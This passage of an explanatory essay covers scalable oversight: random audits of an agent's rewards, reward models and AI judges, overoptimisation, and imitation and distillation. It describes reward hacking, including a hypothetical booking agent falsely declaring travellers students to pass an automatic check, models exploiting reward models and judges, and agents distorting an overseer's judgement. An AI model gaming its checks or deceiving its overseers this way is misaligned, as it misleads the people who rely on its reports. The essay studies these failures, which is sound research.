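exactly what the agent would have received if she had rated every trial. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ makes each audited trial stand in for all the trials that nobody audited.

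The drawback is noise. The correction equals $(A-R)/\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is

$$\varepsilon\cdot\frac{(A-R)^2}{\varepsilon^2} - (A-R)^2 = (A-R)^2\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

If 1 per cent of trials are audited and the gap between $A$ and $R$ is a constant 0.1, the standard deviation is about 1, as large as the difference between a failed trip and a good one. A gap of 0.01 reduces it to about 0.1.

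Noise of this kind means the agent needs more trials. The agent choosing between the Madrid connection and the direct flight needed about forty trips to tell them apart. With a constant gap of 0.1 it would need about 280, and the overseer would look at about three of them. With a gap of 0.01 it would need about 42. Rare audits are therefore a good choice when trials take few resources, as in a simulated booking system, and a poor one when each trial takes many.

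### Rare, large mistakes

A rare gap between $R$ and $A$ is harder to handle than a constant one. Suppose they agree except on one trial in 10,000, when the agent falsely declares the traveller a student. The automatic check scores that trip 1 and the overseer would score it 0. A million trials contain about a hundred such trips. If she audits 1 per cent of trials, she sees about one of them, and the correction is −100. The reward is still unbiased, since that single penalty cancels a hundred undeserved points. But the agent completes a million trials, on average, before she catches a false declaration, and there is a 37 per cent chance that she catches none of the hundred.

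This problem can't be detected from the amount of noise. These rare errors produce a standard deviation of about 0.1, the same as a constant gap of 0.01 produces, so a developer who chose $\varepsilon$ by the noise alone would treat occasional fraud the same as a small, constant error. Training programs also often cap the size of a single update to keep learning stable, and a cap could remove most of the −100 when it finally arrives.

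How much the delay matters depends on how much harm one mistake can do. If the agent started declaring every tenth traveller a student, the overseer would see a case about once in a thousand trials, and training would soon discourage the habit. Random audits are good at catching habits, but they can't prevent an act that does irreparable harm the first time. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and average performance matters, from high-stakes settings, where the worst case matters. For high-stakes settings, they propose generating examples that make the model fail and training on those.

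Christiano's essay recognises the same limit. He argues that an agent with a good model of the world needs very few ratings, because it can predict the overseer's verdict. In his view, the need to handle "adversarial errors" sets the minimum for how often the agent must consult her. In *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), he explains that longer training does not remove the problem, because some features of the domain will never have appeared in the training data, so nobody can declare the learning finished. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), he considers having a red team, a group that tries to provoke failures, search for such cases in advance. He sees serious problems with this approach and does not think it can work on its own.

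Choosing which trials to audit can help more than auditing a larger share of them. Suppose a filter that takes little effort to run flags one trial in a thousand, including every false declaration. Auditing half of the flagged trials takes 500 ratings per million trials, compared with 10,000 for random audits, and catches about 50 of the hundred false declarations. Each correction is only −2, because each audited case now stands for two. Christiano recommends picking out important examples to label, or inventing new ones. However, a filter finds only the kinds of mistake it was designed to find, and training on the reward favours the mistakes it misses. The developer would still have to audit some unflagged trials to keep the reward unbiased.

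### A model that predicts approval

If the gap between $R$ and $A$ were constant, the developer could measure it with one audit and add it to every later reward. Christiano's refinement extends this idea to gaps that vary. The developer trains a model, $A'$, to predict the overseer's ratings from all available information, including $R$. The agent receives $A'$ on every trial, plus a correction of $(A-A')/\varepsilon$ on audited trials. Christiano suggests setting $\varepsilon$ roughly equal to the predictor's root-mean-square error. A typical correction is then about 1, no larger than an ordinary reward, and if the predictor's error is 0.01, the developer needs to audit 1 per cent of trials.

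Predictors of this kind have since become standard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer a person would choose. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. If a chatbot's whole answer counts as one action, this is approval-based training with $A'$ in place of $A$. An AI judge, which is a general language model instructed to give a verdict, does a similar job without special training. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use such verdicts to train reward models and filter synthetic data, because human annotation is slow and costly.

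Christiano's correction is often missing from these systems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most pipelines for evaluating language models either treat the judge's output as true or adjust it using rules of thumb, such as varying the prompt.

### What the labels cost

AI verdicts have been cheap for some time. *JudgeLM* (2023) spent about 4,000 dollars on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, or 4 cents each. Even so, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) stopped using one of its four commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5, because of the cost. At 4 cents each, verdicts on a million trials would cost 40,000 dollars. If a careful human audit cost 20 dollars per trial, auditing 1 per cent of the trials would add 200,000 dollars, compared with 20 million for auditing all of them. Human audits would still make up most of the cost, which explains why recent work tries to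 manage with fewer human labels.

Choosing more informative comparisons can reduce the amount of feedback needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on choices between pairs of answers. The model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and a reward model with a hundred slightly different scoring heads selected the pair on which the heads disagreed most. When the task was to say whether a remark was positive or negative, a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would have provided almost no information, so the reward model selected "positive" and "Neutral" instead. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000. Updating both models continually, instead of collecting all the choices first, also helped.

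Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices would match a billion, but they extrapolated this thousandfold reduction from fitted curves. A larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the human raters and also scored the results. The experiment therefore measures how many choices a system needs to learn to score well with that model, and real people may be less consistent.

Another way is to combine a few human labels with many AI ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analysed the statistical version of Christiano's scheme, called prediction-powered inference. To estimate how often a model answers correctly, an evaluator averages a judge's verdicts over many answers, then adds the average difference between the true and predicted scores on a few human-labelled ones. The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the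 judge's verdicts and the truth. At best, the human labels count for

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number. Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the judged model is right. In that case, a thousand human labels and any number of AI verdicts are worth at most two thousand human labels.

A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee even that much. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, a judge that approves everything agrees with the truth 95 per cent of the time but doesn't help find the mistakes. When Dorner and colleagues tested AI judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on two standard benchmarks, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Their theorem allows larger savings where judging is substantially easier than doing the task.

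The theorem also assumes that the evaluator labels answers at random and insists on an unbiased estimate. Asghari and colleagues drop the random choice of labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, drop the demand for an unbiased result and apply the idea to training. They show that an unbiased correction almost always leaves a minimum of noise, which depends on the number of human labels and which no quantity of AI labels can remove. Their method corrects the AI labels only partly. With unlimited AI labels, the best weight for the human correction is

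$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where $B$ is the systematic error that the AI labels introduce into training, $n$ is the number of human labels, and $S$ is the part of the noise in the human labels that the AI labels cannot explain. If $B^2$ is 0.01 and $S$ is 1, the weight is about a third with 50 human labels and 98 per cent with 5,000.

Frankel and colleagues tested this on a model with 3 billion parameters and about 60,000 preference pairs. With human labels on 5 per cent of the pairs, the trained model picked the preferred answer 72 per cent of the time. Training on human labels alone reached only 68 per cent, even with labels on 30 per cent of the pairs. The AI labels in this test were simulated by flipping a random tenth of the human ones, and random mistakes are easier to average out than a real judge's biases. The team also used real reward models to label data for training a new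 one, and accuracy rose in every case. But it rose from 66 to 71 per cent even when the labels matched people's choices no more often than chance, so some of the gain must come from something other than good AI labels.

A partial correction makes sense when the aim is average quality. It is less suitable for the false student declarations, because a judge that misses one case in 10,000 has a tiny average error, so the formula would give the human correction little weight.

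A small number of labels can also improve the judge itself. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), researchers used 3,349 human labels to fit a simple read-out of a judge's internal signals, which raised accuracy from 70.0 to 75.3 per cent. Retraining the whole judge on the same labels lowered accuracy to 65.9 per cent, though the researchers had not tuned the retraining.

### Optimising hard against the prediction

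A predictor that is accurate on the answers people have rated can still be a poor target for optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation concentrates on answers the predictor greatly overrates, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the rated data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one such predictor, a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model being trained learned this pattern and kept apologising until training collapsed.

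Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised a language model against the smaller ones while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell. In one method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. For this method the gold score followed

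$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the system's behaviour has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. On this curve the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

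More labels raised the gold score and reduced its later decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found overoptimisation in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, too.

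Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their model the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting behaviour. Beyond a certain point, optimising harder against the same labels brings no further gain and risks a loss. In best-of-n sampling, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing among roughly ten times as many answers. They tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and it fitted well. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the firm result is that returns to extra labels diminish very quickly. On the bare formula, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take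 a trillion.

This seems to count against Christiano's hope that the cost of labels need not grow with the agent's ability, since a fixed number of comparisons supports only a limited gain. But the formula measures the gain over the starting model, which may already have learned a lot from unrated data. It also assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance, whereas Asghari and colleagues gained so much partly because they did not.

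The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured occurs when a developer relies on a fixed $A'$ and never corrects it. In Christiano's scheme, people keep auditing answers as the agent changes. If half of all answers came to contain a needless apology, auditing 1 per cent of a thousand answers would turn up about five examples. But optimisation could make the predictor less accurate on exactly the answers the agent now gives. If its error rose from 0.01 to 0.1, Christiano's rule would require audits on 10 per cent of trials, and the cost of human feedback would grow tenfold.

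Developers can retrain the predictor on fresh labels, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round of retraining helps less than the one before. It also reports that judges that reason before scoring do better than simpler ones on test data, but often lose this advantage once a model trains against them. Test accuracy can also hide errors. In *CriticHack* (2026), the evaluation of a visual reward model for robots masked its errors on the cases that optimisation amplifies.

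### What remains unproved

Christiano calls his reasoning informal and says that the theory needed to make it precise does not exist yet. One premise is that learning what the overseer approves of is no harder when the task is harder. This is believable for honesty and courtesy, since a traveller objects to a false declaration on a weekend trip as much as on a world tour. It is less believable for skill, because $A'$ would need to know a good deal about chips to predict whether a careful overseer would approve of a new chip design. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of the mistakes that strong models make, which also suggests that the predictor's error, and with it the number of audits, could grow as agents improve.

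Audits also correct the agent only towards $A$, so even rating every trial would not help if the overseer is predictably wrong. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that an agent trained on human ratings has an incentive to propose actions that distort a person's judgement as soon as she sees them, and that some safety researchers consider this fatal to the approach. The overseer's deliberation also has to be short enough to carry out, perhaps a week's work with existing AI systems. Christiano calls it "a big open question" whether she would then know enough to judge the agent's proposals.

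## What does it cost to copy someone whose abilities differ from yours?

An approval-trained agent can reach a result in any way the overseer approves of, but an imitator has to do it the demonstrator's way, even if another way would suit it better. That is why Christiano conceded a disadvantage for imitation but not for approval. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he says the key problem is that learning to imitate is often harder than achieving the goal by other means. He worried less about the more common objection, that a copy can never surpass a human, because the human can use AI systems while demonstrating.

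This problem arises only when an agent can't do everything its demonstrator does. A machine can be unable to match a person at one part of a job even if it is far better at another.

### The robot that learns to fail

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a robot learning to stack blocks from a human. The human succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds. The rest of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can knock the pile over almost exactly as the human does.

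| Outcome | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked in 3 seconds | 0.95 | 0 |
| Stacked in 10 seconds | 0 | $p$ |
| Collapsed | 0.05 | $1-p$ |

Anyone would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly every time, so that $p=1$. To see what the closest copy would do, we can use the KL divergence again, this time to measure how far the robot's behaviour $R$ is from the human's behaviour $H$:

$$D(R\,\|\,H)=\sum_x R(x)\ln\frac{R(x)}{H(x)}.$$

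If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because she never does that and the sum therefore includes $p\ln(p/0)$. If the robot always fails, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.05)=\ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so by this measure the best copy is a robot that fails every time.

Ordinary imitation learning raises the probability of the demonstrator's recorded actions, which amounts to minimising the divergence in the other direction, $D(H\,\|\,R)$. The robot can never stack the blocks in three seconds, so this sum includes $0.95\ln(0.95/0)$, which is infinite. The divergence is therefore infinite whatever the robot does, and cannot be used to choose between its options. Deleting the demonstrations that the robot cannot match would make things worse, because only the collapses would remain.

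The problem remains even if the human's probability of stacking slowly is slightly above zero. If she stacks slowly once in a million trials, the robot minimises $D(R\,\|\,H)$ by matching its ratio of successes to failures to her ratio of slow stacks to collapses, so it succeeds about once in 50,000 attempts.

Christiano adds that always failing makes the robot as hard as possible to tell from the human. That is true, but a useful robot does equally well on one version of this test, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose a judge sees a single trial, equally likely to be the human's or the robot's, and guesses whose it is. Her best guesses are right 97.5 per cent of the time when the robot always fails, and just as often when it fails 5 per cent of the time and otherwise stacks slowly.

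### When the demonstrator can see more

A similar problem arises when the demonstrator has information that the learner lacks. Suppose an airline tells a travel agent each morning which of two flights it will cancel, and she always books the other. The two flights look identical to the learner, so the best it can do by copying her is to choose between them at random, which strands half its travellers. A third flight might get 90 per cent of travellers there on time. A learner trained on outcomes could discover this, but an imitator would have no reason to book the third flight because the travel agent never does.

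*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes the general effect. The learner averages over whatever it cannot see, and in many situations this can leave it acting uniformly at random. The paper proposes relying on imitation where the learner can confidently reproduce the teacher's action from its own observations, and on reward elsewhere.

Imitating a teacher with different abilities can leave a student worse off than having no teacher. In *RAIL* (2026), students that learned by reinforcement learning alone beat those trained with standard imitation methods on two tasks, Corners and TunnelVision. Having the teacher advise students in situations they had reached themselves worked better than plain copying, but it did not remove the mismatch between teacher and student. In every task, the best students learned from a teacher that the researchers had made compatible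 with them.

### Is copying harder than doing?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a person's output can take more intelligence than producing it. Somebody who writes "8,051 = 83 × 97" may have chosen the primes first and simply multiplied them. A language model that predicts the line from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to factor it. With large enough primes, nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky's simplest example is a person who makes up nonsense words and ends with "mongo". The model has to predict words that she can choose freely. He concludes that developers train language models on a task that is harder than being a human.

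This is a good reply to the belief that a model trained on human text cannot become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that such a model could eventually become much smarter than a human. But he thought the difficulty of perfect prediction was weak evidence of how hard it is to reach a useful level of prediction. He imagined playing rock-paper-scissors and seeing your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, yet anyone can win a third of the games by playing at random. He thought predicting text as well as GPT-4 did was probably much easier than matching humans at what humans do.

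Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that a predictor with limited resources would not waste them on a person's random slips. The simplest way to predict her systematic mistakes is often to go through the same steps that led her to them. On this view, a model can learn a lot of useful reasoning from people long before it can predict "mongo".

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models at guessing the next token, a word or part of a word, in passages from the web. Sixty participants made 18,530 guesses in all and were right 29 per cent of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56 per cent. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, were still no better than average. Unfamiliarity with tokens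 may explain part of the difference, which shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

People can evidently write text without being good at predicting it, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests. But the small model also supports Christiano's reply, because it predicted text better than people did while far larger models were still worse than people at answering questions and writing code. Whether copying is harder than doing therefore depends on how well one has to do each.

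The practical disadvantage of imitation comes from what a learner with limited capacity learns first. Ordinary training on text gives every token the same weight. If a travel agent's record contains one choice of flight and a message of 200 tokens, the flight accounts for one prediction in 201. A large model can learn both how she writes and how she chooses, but a small one may improve its predictions more by learning her greetings than by learning why she avoids short connections in Madrid. An agent trained on whether the trip worked out could ignore her greetings. The developer can give the important choices more weight, but somebody has to decide which ones are important.

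### What the repairs cost

One remedy is to give the demonstrator an AI assistant. She could operate the robot's arm by remote control, telling it where to put each block while another program handles the basic movements. Her demonstrations would then take ten seconds, and the robot could match them. With better assistants she could demonstrate things that no unaided human can do, which is the idea behind amplification. But the developer has to build the assistant and then collect new demonstrations, because the old records of her stacking by hand are no use. An exact copy would also fail as often as she does, even if the robot could do better.

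In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the demonstrator deliberately do the task in a way the learner can manage. He describes a game between Hugh, a human, Arthur, the AI system being trained, and Eva, another AI system that guesses whether Hugh or Arthur did a piece of work. Training rewards Arthur for passing as Hugh. Hugh tries to pass as Arthur, but he must always complete the task. With the blocks, Eva would soon learn that fast stacking means Hugh, so he would slow down to ten seconds. Arthur could then pass by stacking slowly, but he would give himself away if his pile collapsed, because Hugh's never does.

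Christiano gives a similar example from a video game. A human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player cannot learn to do. Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human, so training pushes the AI player to try to collect them. It ends up with very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human in other ways. The human can fix this by no longer collecting stars and letting Eva look for another difference.

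Nobody has to write a formal definition of success for this game, and Arthur never optimises the result directly. But he can learn only what both he and Hugh can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur learns no way of moving at all. Christiano calls this shared ability the "intersection" and notes that it may be much weaker than either's abilities. Making up the difference would take further rounds of amplification, and Christiano was less certain that they would work here than with approval. Hugh also has to understand what lets Eva identify him, so she must explain her guesses or give detailed feedback. Christiano calls the procedure labour-intensive, but hopes that a trained Arthur would need Hugh only for occasional checks.

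The developer can also stop asking for a copy and have someone rate the robot's attempts. If the rater gives 1 for a fast stack, 0.8 for a slow one and 0 for a collapse, the robot will stack slowly every time. This turns imitation into approval-based training, so the developer has to pay for ratings and the robot may learn to exploit the rater's mistakes. It also gives up the appealing guarantee that a copy never does anything its user wouldn't do, although Christiano points out that an imperfect copy never offered that guarantee. Alternatively, the developer can infer the human's goal from her demonstrations and optimise that, but the goal is then a guess. Christiano thought that falling back on maximisation, in either form, was sensible and the only response that anyone really understood at the time.

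### Small models with strong teachers

Developers often train a small language model (the student) to copy the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). This method, called distillation, has produced some very capable small models, but it can go wrong when the student and teacher differ too much.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on a broad range of conversations did not improve the models' scores on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and sometimes lowered them. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Copying worked much better for a narrow purpose. A model trained on about 6,000 examples of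 factual questions came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that kind.

Later teachers wrote out long chains of reasoning before they answered. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500 in mathematics. One teacher wrote long solutions in which it reflected on its own steps, and another of the same size wrote short ones. These are the average scores on five benchmarks for the six students from the Qwen family:

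| Student's parameters | After long solutions | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The four Llama students followed the same pattern. This fits Christiano's expectation that copying would not become radically harder as AI systems improve, at least when the learner improves and the teacher stays the same. Training the 3-billion-parameter student on a mix of one long solution for every four short ones raised its score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

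However, Li and colleagues compared the students only with one another. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiment and also tested the students before training. In most cases training had made them worse, so the teacher that seemed better had often just harmed its student less. The original experiment had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of a strong teacher's advantages.

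Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers outscored untrained students by more than 30 points on average, and let each teacher supply all its correct solutions. Most students now improved. When the teachers differed in size, the smallest students still did better with the weaker one on eight of the eleven tasks where copying reliably helped. When the teachers differed in reasoning length, this happened on only two of ten. But where one teacher was much better at the task, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because they had more correct solutions to learn from, not because the reasoning in each one was better. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, so the counts are rough.

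A teacher model's ability is a poor guide to how well it teaches. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) paired eleven teachers with five students. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.1 on the mathematics tests, and a student with 3 billion parameters scored 29.6 after learning from it. The same student scored 34.2 with Qwen-3-8B, whose own score was 82.5, and 30.6 with the weakest teacher, Magistral-Small, whose own score was 71.0. But weaker teachers were not always better, since the second-weakest produced the worst result, 18.2.

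A ratio based on the student's own predictions was a better predictor of success. Yang and colleagues ranked each of the teacher's tokens among the student's predictions, then divided the average rank by the average surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave the token. A low ratio means that the student was unlikely to write those tokens but already ranked them among its better options. The ratio's rank correlation with the students' later performance averaged 0.86 in absolute value. Students therefore seem to learn best from solutions that are close to what they would write but that they would rarely produce themselves.

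In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) made a series of teachers by blending a long-reasoning model with a short-answer model in different proportions. They ruled out wrong teacher answers as an explanation by using only problems that every teacher had solved. Three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters still scored lower after training than before in 41 of 54 combinations. The length of the teachers' answers cannot be the whole reason, because scores also fell in six of the nine combinations that used the pure short-answer model.

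The students did pick up their teachers' habit of writing words such as "wait" and "recheck". Training on different long-reasoning teachers changed a student's weights in partly the same way, and Kim and colleagues could largely remove the habit by undoing these shared changes. None of their edits to the weights raised average accuracy above that of the untrained students. Like the robot with the blocks, these students copied some of their teacher's behaviour without getting its results.

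Researchers have also tried adapting the teacher to the student. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, first trained a 3-billion-parameter teacher to match the predictions of a 0.5-billion-parameter student. On a task about dates, this raised the student's accuracy after distillation from 30.2 to 38.5 per cent. As training continued, though, the teacher learned the student's errors. The teacher's accuracy fell from 59.2 to 43.8 per cent, and the student's fell back to 29.0 per cent.

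Lei and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the teacher for staying close to the student's predictions, avoiding unnecessary length and getting the right answer. The student's average score on four benchmarks was 33.1 before distillation, 39.2 after ordinary distillation and 45.5 after distillation from the retrained teacher. The teacher's average accuracy did not fall, but the teacher would need retraining for each new student, and that training itself depends on an outcome reward. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) applies a similar idea to control tasks such as robot navigation, where the teacher loses reward for actions that the student cannot imitate from its own observations.

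These language-model experiments measure how much a badly matched teacher hurts a student's performance. They do not show that the same students would have done better with outcome reward, and there is some reason to doubt it. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning makes strong models good at solving problems, not at teaching, but that small models can struggle to learn advanced reasoning through reinforcement learning alone. For a small model, copying a well-chosen teacher may still work better than training on outcome reward.

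## How much data does each method need, and how do errors grow with task length?

Even an AI that can do everything its demonstrator does will make occasional mistakes. In a long task, one mistake can lead to others, because the demonstrator's records cover only the situations she got into. If the travel agent never selects the wrong month, her records don't show how to get back from a page of flights in the wrong month, so an AI that has copied her has to guess when it lands on that page.

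### How one slip becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how large this loss can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose the copier departs from the demonstrator's choice with an average probability of ε per step, measured in the situations the demonstrator encounters. If the task has $H$ steps and each bad step loses at most 1 point, the copier can lose up to about $\varepsilon H^2$ points more than the demonstrator. With ε = 0.001 and $H$ = 100, the extra loss can reach about 10 points out of a possible 100. If the task were twice as long, it could reach about 40 points.

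Task length affects the loss twice, because a longer task gives the copier more chances to slip and leaves more steps for each slip to spoil. If the errors are spread evenly and one slip ruins everything after it, the expected loss is about 4.9 points. It reaches the full 10 points when all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps allows a 10 per cent chance of error on the first step and none later, which means a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 points.

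*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer first trains the learner on ordinary demonstrations. Then the learner attempts the task, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The developer adds the expert's answers to the old data, retrains the learner on everything, and repeats. If the learner lands on the wrong month, the expert now shows it how to get back to the right one.

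This helps only if there is a way back. Let $Q^E(s,a)$ be the total future reward if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let $a^E$ be the action she would have taken. The recoverability condition is that

$$Q^E(s,a^E) - Q^E(s,a) \le u$$

for every action in every situation the learner reaches. In other words, one wrong action costs at most $u$ points if the expert then does her best to repair it. The learner's total loss is then at most $u\varepsilon H$, where ε is now its error rate on its own path. If a slip costs 1 point, the loss in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. Selecting the wrong month is a slip of this kind. If the agent has paid for a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city, however, $u$ may be as large as the number of steps left, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

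DAgger also takes more of the expert's time. In the theorem, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the task's length. A hundred rounds of one 100-step attempt each would require 10,000 answers from the expert. These answers can't come from existing records, because nobody knows in advance which mistakes the learner will make.

In another method, generative adversarial imitation learning, the learner practises the task instead of getting answers from the expert. Training rewards it for passing as the expert, as in Christiano's game with Eva, except that the expert doesn't adapt to the learner. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, proved that this method's possible loss grows in proportion to the effective length of the task, not to its square. But they measure the learner's error differently for the two methods, so the result doesn't guarantee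 that the adversarial method does better on every task.

### When plain copying is enough

Ross and Bagnell's formula takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how low a given number of demonstrations can bring the loss, and their answer is much more favourable to plain copying. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, they proved that the copier's loss is at most

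$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the most reward anyone can earn in the whole task, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, a policy being a complete rule for what to do in every situation.

The formula does not include the length of the task. Suppose a trip earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the learner chooses among a million policies using 1,000 demonstrations. With 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate will be at most 14 percentage points higher than the expert's, whether a trip takes 20 actions or 2,000. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals the task length $H$, and the loss can grow linearly with $H$, but not quadratically.

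The proof is based on the first moment when the copier and the expert would choose differently. Until then they have followed the same path, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whether it is measured on the copier's runs or the expert's. Once they differ, the copier can lose at most $R$, however many unfamiliar situations follow. Training that raises the probability of the recorded actions in effect fits the probability of each whole demonstration, which limits the chance of differing by an amount that depends on $n$ and not on $H$. The older result still holds for a fixed error rate per step, but the newer one shows that, under certain conditions, this rate falls as the demonstrations get longer, even if their number stays the same.

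The conditions are hard to meet because one of the learner's possible policies has to match the expert exactly. If none does, the loss can again grow with the length of the task. The small students that struggled to copy strong teachers may have had no such policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners with this limitation and recommends letting them practise, so that they see the situations their own mistakes lead to and can learn to recover.

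The learner must also share parameters across all steps, as a language model does by using the same weights to choose every word. A learner with a separate rule for each step may need a number of demonstrations that grows with $H^2$ when every step earns reward. The same growth can occur if the expert varies her choices at random. Halving the learner's loss then generally takes four times as many demonstrations, instead of twice as many.

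When the conditions hold, DAgger has no general advantage. Foster and colleagues prove that on some tasks a learner that can question the expert still loses on the order of $H/n$, the same as a plain copier, even when all its mistakes are recoverable. They also tested plain copying on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and found that longer episodes did not increase the loss. The loss did grow in a task where the agent had to close sets of brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complicated expert.

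Foster and colleagues construct an example in which learning from approval can take far less data than imitation. The expert's first action follows a rule that is very hard to learn, but a learner that knows the value of each action does not need to copy it. If someone tells the learner these values in the situations it reaches itself, it masters the task in a handful of attempts. Without them, it may need arbitrarily many demonstrations, even if it can ask the expert what she would do. Adding the values to old demonstrations does not help, because they don't cover the situations that only the learner gets into. The example is contrived, as they acknowledge, but it shows that good ratings can save an agent from copying things that don't matter.

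### When actions are continuous

A booking agent either clicks on a flight or doesn't, so it can match its demonstrator's choice exactly. But a robot arm that should turn 30 degrees may turn 29.99, departing from the demonstration at the first step. The argument based on when the learner first departs from the demonstration then gives no useful limit on its errors.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task that has continuous actions. For example, an error that grows by 10 per cent at each step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Exponential growth can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves, and even with a smooth and predictable expert. The result covers every method that learns only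 from demonstrations, provided that the copier's policy is also smooth and any randomness in it doesn't depend on the situation.

The proof uses two systems that an agent cannot distinguish using the demonstrations alone. For example, two robot arms might both come to rest if left alone, but the correction that steadies one makes the other swing more and more. An agent that did nothing would be safe with either arm, but it wouldn't be copying the expert. If it copies her corrections without knowing which arm it has, it may turn a small wobble into a large one. An agent that practised with the arm would soon discover which one it had.

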